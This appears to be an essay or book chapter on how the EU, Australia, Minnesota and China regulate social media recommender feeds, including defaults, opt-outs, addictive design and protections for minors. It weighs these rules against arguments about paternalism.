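The EU's Digital Services Act requires disclosure and some choice, but it doesn't specify which values a feed should promote. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders, meaning the criteria that matter most and why. If a platform offers several versions of its recommender, it must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

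Telling users how a feed ranks posts does little by itself to change what they see. A user who learned that a comment counts for ten times as much as a like would understand why a jibe about a politician appeared above a nurse's explanation of a drug trial, but would still see the jibe first. Article 38 gives that user an alternative without profiling, though not necessarily a good one. The alternative could be a list of the most popular posts in the country, and the jibe might well top that list too.

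Meta offered an unprofiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, but the profiled feed came back when someone closed the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued in September 2025, shortly before a national election. On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act. It ordered the company to keep Dutch users' choice when they reopened the app or moved around it, and to make the option easy to find. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts the case.

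The court reasoned that people who had deliberately chosen an unprofiled feed didn't reverse that choice by moving to another section. Making them choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". Similar reasoning supports keeping Maya's pause on disaster videos in place after she watches one about the flood.

Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users still didn't have them in mid-March. The election had taken place on 29 October, so the changes came too late to help the voters whose access to information had made the case urgent. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order applies only in the Netherlands.

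It is also unclear how many people will use the option. In August 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, invited bids for research into how often people switch to a feed not based on profiling or change other settings.

### An off switch for addictive features

In preliminary findings in July 2026, the Commission said that Meta had not properly assessed how its design affected users' physical and mental wellbeing. It suggested that features such as highly personalised recommendations could put the brain into "autopilot mode".

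On 11 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover such features in consumer law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after the Act enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

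Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it, but the Article 10 test depends on the likely effect, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by showing that an algorithm had produced the design without human direction. An annex would ban certain practices outright, such as repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision.

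The Act is less strict about addictive features. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and some interactions with AI. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that adults would be able to turn off features that companies design to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then protect a person's decision to scroll for another hour, even though no money changes hands.

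The Commission considered requiring companies to leave these features off until a user turned them on. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, says the Commission rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the off switches, like cookie banners, to have confusing controls that annoy people until politicians weaken the rules. Another worry is that a company might cite its off switch as a defence for a design that would otherwise count as manipulative.

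Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, defended the proposal by saying that many consumers want these features, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). "For adults, we want choice and transparency," she said. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show what the default should be, because people who want autoplay could still turn it on if it started switched off. The Commission's consultation doesn't show this either. Of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in, but they were already the people most worried about them.

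### What Instagram's 50% figure shows

On 8 September 2026, Australia's government released a draft Digital Duty of Care law for targeted consultation. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) explains that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask whether their default feed should include content that the algorithm recommends for them personally. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that fines could reach A$109 million and that most experts would have preferred personalised content to be off unless users asked for it.

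Two days later, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that when people switch to a newest-first feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction drops sharply. He said such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Constantin (2026) replies in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that the law's supporters are hoping for less engagement.

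The 50% figure alone is weak evidence for either side. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling, a visit consists of items the user wants on reflection and items the user views only out of temptation. The example below uses invented figures and assumes that each wanted item is worth 1 more than the time it takes, while each unwanted item wastes time worth 1.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total viewed | Net value to user |
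|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Newest first, if it is mainly less tempting | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Newest first, if it is mainly less interesting | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Engagement falls by half in both newest-first feeds, but one leaves the user better off and the other worse off. The figure shows that ranking greatly affects how much some people use Instagram, but not whether they want to use it that much. The phrase "as much as" also makes the figure an upper limit rather than an average.

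The drop in satisfaction is better evidence for Mosseri's side, and Constantin passes over it too quickly. If people say they like the newest-first feed less, that is a reason to think it serves them worse, at least by their current tastes. The weight of this evidence depends on who was in the comparison and when they answered. Someone who has relied on ranking for ten years may follow hundreds of accounts they no longer care about, because the algorithm hid most of the posts. They would strongly dislike their first week without ranking, but a month later they might have unfollowed half of those accounts. If Instagram assigned people to the newest-first feed, their answers would also be weak evidence of how people who had asked for it would feel.

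The limited outside evidence is less dramatic than Mosseri's account. In Milli and colleagues' audit, Twitter users wanted to see the tweets chosen by engagement ranking only slightly more than the newest ones. The audit asked about individual tweets on a different platform, so it doesn't refute Mosseri, but he has an obvious commercial interest in the matter.

Mosseri is probably right about the brands. Constantin blames Instagram's ranking for professional accounts' habit of posting so much, but a newest-first feed rewards frequent posting too. Mosseri's point is a reasonable objection to making newest-first the default for everybody, but a weak one to asking people which feed they want, since anyone who dislikes the result can switch back.

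### Long-term value as a legal standard

A law can also require platforms to follow users' stated wishes while still personalising. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, Minnesota has passed a Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act that would require accessible controls for stating content preferences and limit optimisation that ignores those preferences. To show why controls alone aren't enough, the article cites a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, on a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked over 100 times for less distressing medical content and kept getting it.

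The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, has drafted a model bill that would require platforms to let users express their preferences clearly and to take "all reasonable steps" to follow them. Platforms would also have to design their default feeds for long-term value to the user, and run public tests that let outsiders judge the effect of changes to an algorithm. The bill has no legal force unless a legislature adopts or adapts it.

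Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Each platform may choose its own way of serving them, but it needs evidence that users have actually expressed such wishes. The guidance ranks the possible evidence roughly as follows:

1. what users say through controls and settings;
2. the accounts they have chosen to follow, if they haven't used the controls;
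3. survey answers;
4. predictions that extend some users' settings or survey answers to everyone else.

Engagement, however high, is not sufficient evidence that a design serves its users. If many users regret their time on the platform or report losing control of it, the design is failing them. Outside surveys could check for this.

Of the standards in these laws and proposals, this standard comes closest to considered growth, and it doesn't specify what people ought to value. A listener who wants opera and one who wants more of the same pop could both get what they ask for. But it does specify which of a person's wishes should count, because it favours deliberate wishes over impulsive ones, and Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have settled deliberate preferences.

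The evidence lower down the list is also weaker. Some of Bonsai's participants followed colleagues out of politeness, so a list of followed accounts can mislead. Predictions have the same problem as Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, where people received articles suited to ideals they had never stated. The guidance also allows a platform to apply to everyone the conclusions that a small group of users reached after long deliberation. That may produce a sensible default, but users outside the group have not consented to it. Regret is also an awkward test for growth, since beginners often regret their first attempts.

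### Why children are an exception

Even strong opponents of paternalism usually accept it for children. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but he applied this principle only to people whose faculties have matured. His case for leaving adults alone depends on their being able to learn from argument and experience and generally knowing their own circumstances best. Small children can't yet do much of either, so somebody has to protect them from their own actions as well as from other people.

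Another reason, more specific to recommenders, is that a nine-year-old has few settled second-order desires for a system to draw on. If asked what they would ideally like to watch, they may repeat what their teacher said that week.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the Commission published more than 60 pages of non-binding guidelines on how to do so. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the guidelines recommend, among other things, that platforms make minors' accounts private by default, adapt recommenders to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content, and turn off by default features that can lead to excessive use.

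The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would make some of these measures compulsory. It would bar social media and video platforms from using designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act"), teenagers could open their own accounts at 15, while those aged 13 and 14 could have only a restricted account, set up by a parent and limited to one hour a day.

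Parents could shorten that hour but not extend it, so the limit restricts parents' choices as well as their children's. Mill's argument doesn't justify restricting parents, because they have mature faculties. A better defence is that a common limit helps parents who would struggle to enforce one alone while all their child's friends stayed online.

China's rules for minors regulate content more closely. Article 18 of the 2022 provisions requires providers to develop modes suited to minors and make it easy for them to find information that benefits their physical and mental health. Providers may not lead minors into addiction, or show them content that might encourage unsafe behaviour or violations of "social morals". A separate regulation on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024, requires games, video, livestreaming and social services to offer a minors' mode that adjusts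 hours of use, features and content, with controls for parents. The KIDS Act, by contrast, deals almost entirely with how services work, such as their use of autoplay. Dreyer notes that it therefore depends little on national and cultural judgements about content.

### Where the exception ends

Mill argued that society has all of childhood to prepare people to run their own lives, so if many adults still can't, society has itself to blame and may not go on treating them as children. Any particular age is somewhat arbitrary, since people don't suddenly gain self-control at eighteen. But a fixed age spares adults from having to prove to an official that they are mature enough to choose what they watch.

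Mill extended his exception for children to entire societies that he considered backward, and accepted despotic rule over them if the aim was their improvement. Treating two hours of late-night scrolling as proof that an adult can't manage their own life would be far milder, but it would rely on the same inference that people who make bad choices are like children.

Adults sometimes lose control. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability depends on a person's situation, and that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make anyone easier to exploit. The proposed Digital Fairness Act recognises vulnerability that arises from circumstances only if they are grave enough to impair judgement, so a tired viewer at one in the morning would probably not qualify. Temporary weakness can still justify temporary help, such as a pause that asks viewers whether they want to go on, but not a daily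 limit that they can't lift when they are rested.

Liesbet Sommen, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, has asked why the protections planned for children couldn't cover adults too. Some could, if adults kept the final say. For example, autoplay could be off by default, which is a nudge because adults can still turn it on. Never letting them turn it on would treat them as minors.

The KIDS Act would affect adults too, because its design protections would apply to every user unless the provider had established that the person was over 18. Adults would either give up some privacy to prove their age or get the service built for minors.

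### Is requiring a choice free of paternalism?

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said of his plan, "This is not about giving government control. It's about giving people control", according to InDaily's *Aussies given chance to opt-out of tech giant algorithms* (2026). His description is mostly right for laws that only require an option to exist. Article 38 restricts Meta, and a person using Instagram can ignore the unprofiled feed and lose nothing. Because Article 38 doesn't interfere with the user's liberty, it doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition for paternalism.

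Sunstein has argued that forcing people to choose can itself be paternalistic, because some would rather not choose. Someone who opens Instagram to see a photo of their niece may not have an opinion about recommendation algorithms or want one. If a government makes them decide because it believes that deciding is good for them, it overrides their judgement about how to spend their attention. When users only have to tap once, the interference is trivial and the possible benefit fairly large. A question that returned every week would be harder to defend, and would cause the choice fatigue that the Dutch court objected to.

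A "decide later" button would remove most of the compulsion to choose, but some default would still have to apply to people who press it and to everyone who never opens the settings.

| Law or proposal | What an adult gets by doing nothing |
|---|---|
| China's 2022 rules | Usually a personalised feed, with approved values in the most prominent places |
| Digital Services Act | Usually a profiled feed |
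| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features left on |
| Australian draft law | A notification asking which default feed they want |
| Knight-Georgetown model bill | A feed designed for long-term value |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | The protections for minors, until the provider establishes their age |

Lawmakers still influence users when they leave the default ranking to companies, because no ranking is neutral. They can make that influence easier to justify by choosing a default that users can understand and change, and by forbidding companies to undo a user's choice.

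The options matter as much as the default. Suppose someone wants a feed that helps them learn Spanish. An unprofiled feed can't adjust to how much they already know, while the profiled one uses their data largely to keep them watching. They may object only to the purpose of the profiling. The European and Australian rules deal with whether a feed should be personalised, but not with the purpose of the personalisation, which is what this user cares about. Minnesota's law and the Knight-Georgetown bill come closer to addressing that purpose. Lawmakers who require a choice still decide what the options are, much as the Dutch newspaper did when it offered its readers two goals.
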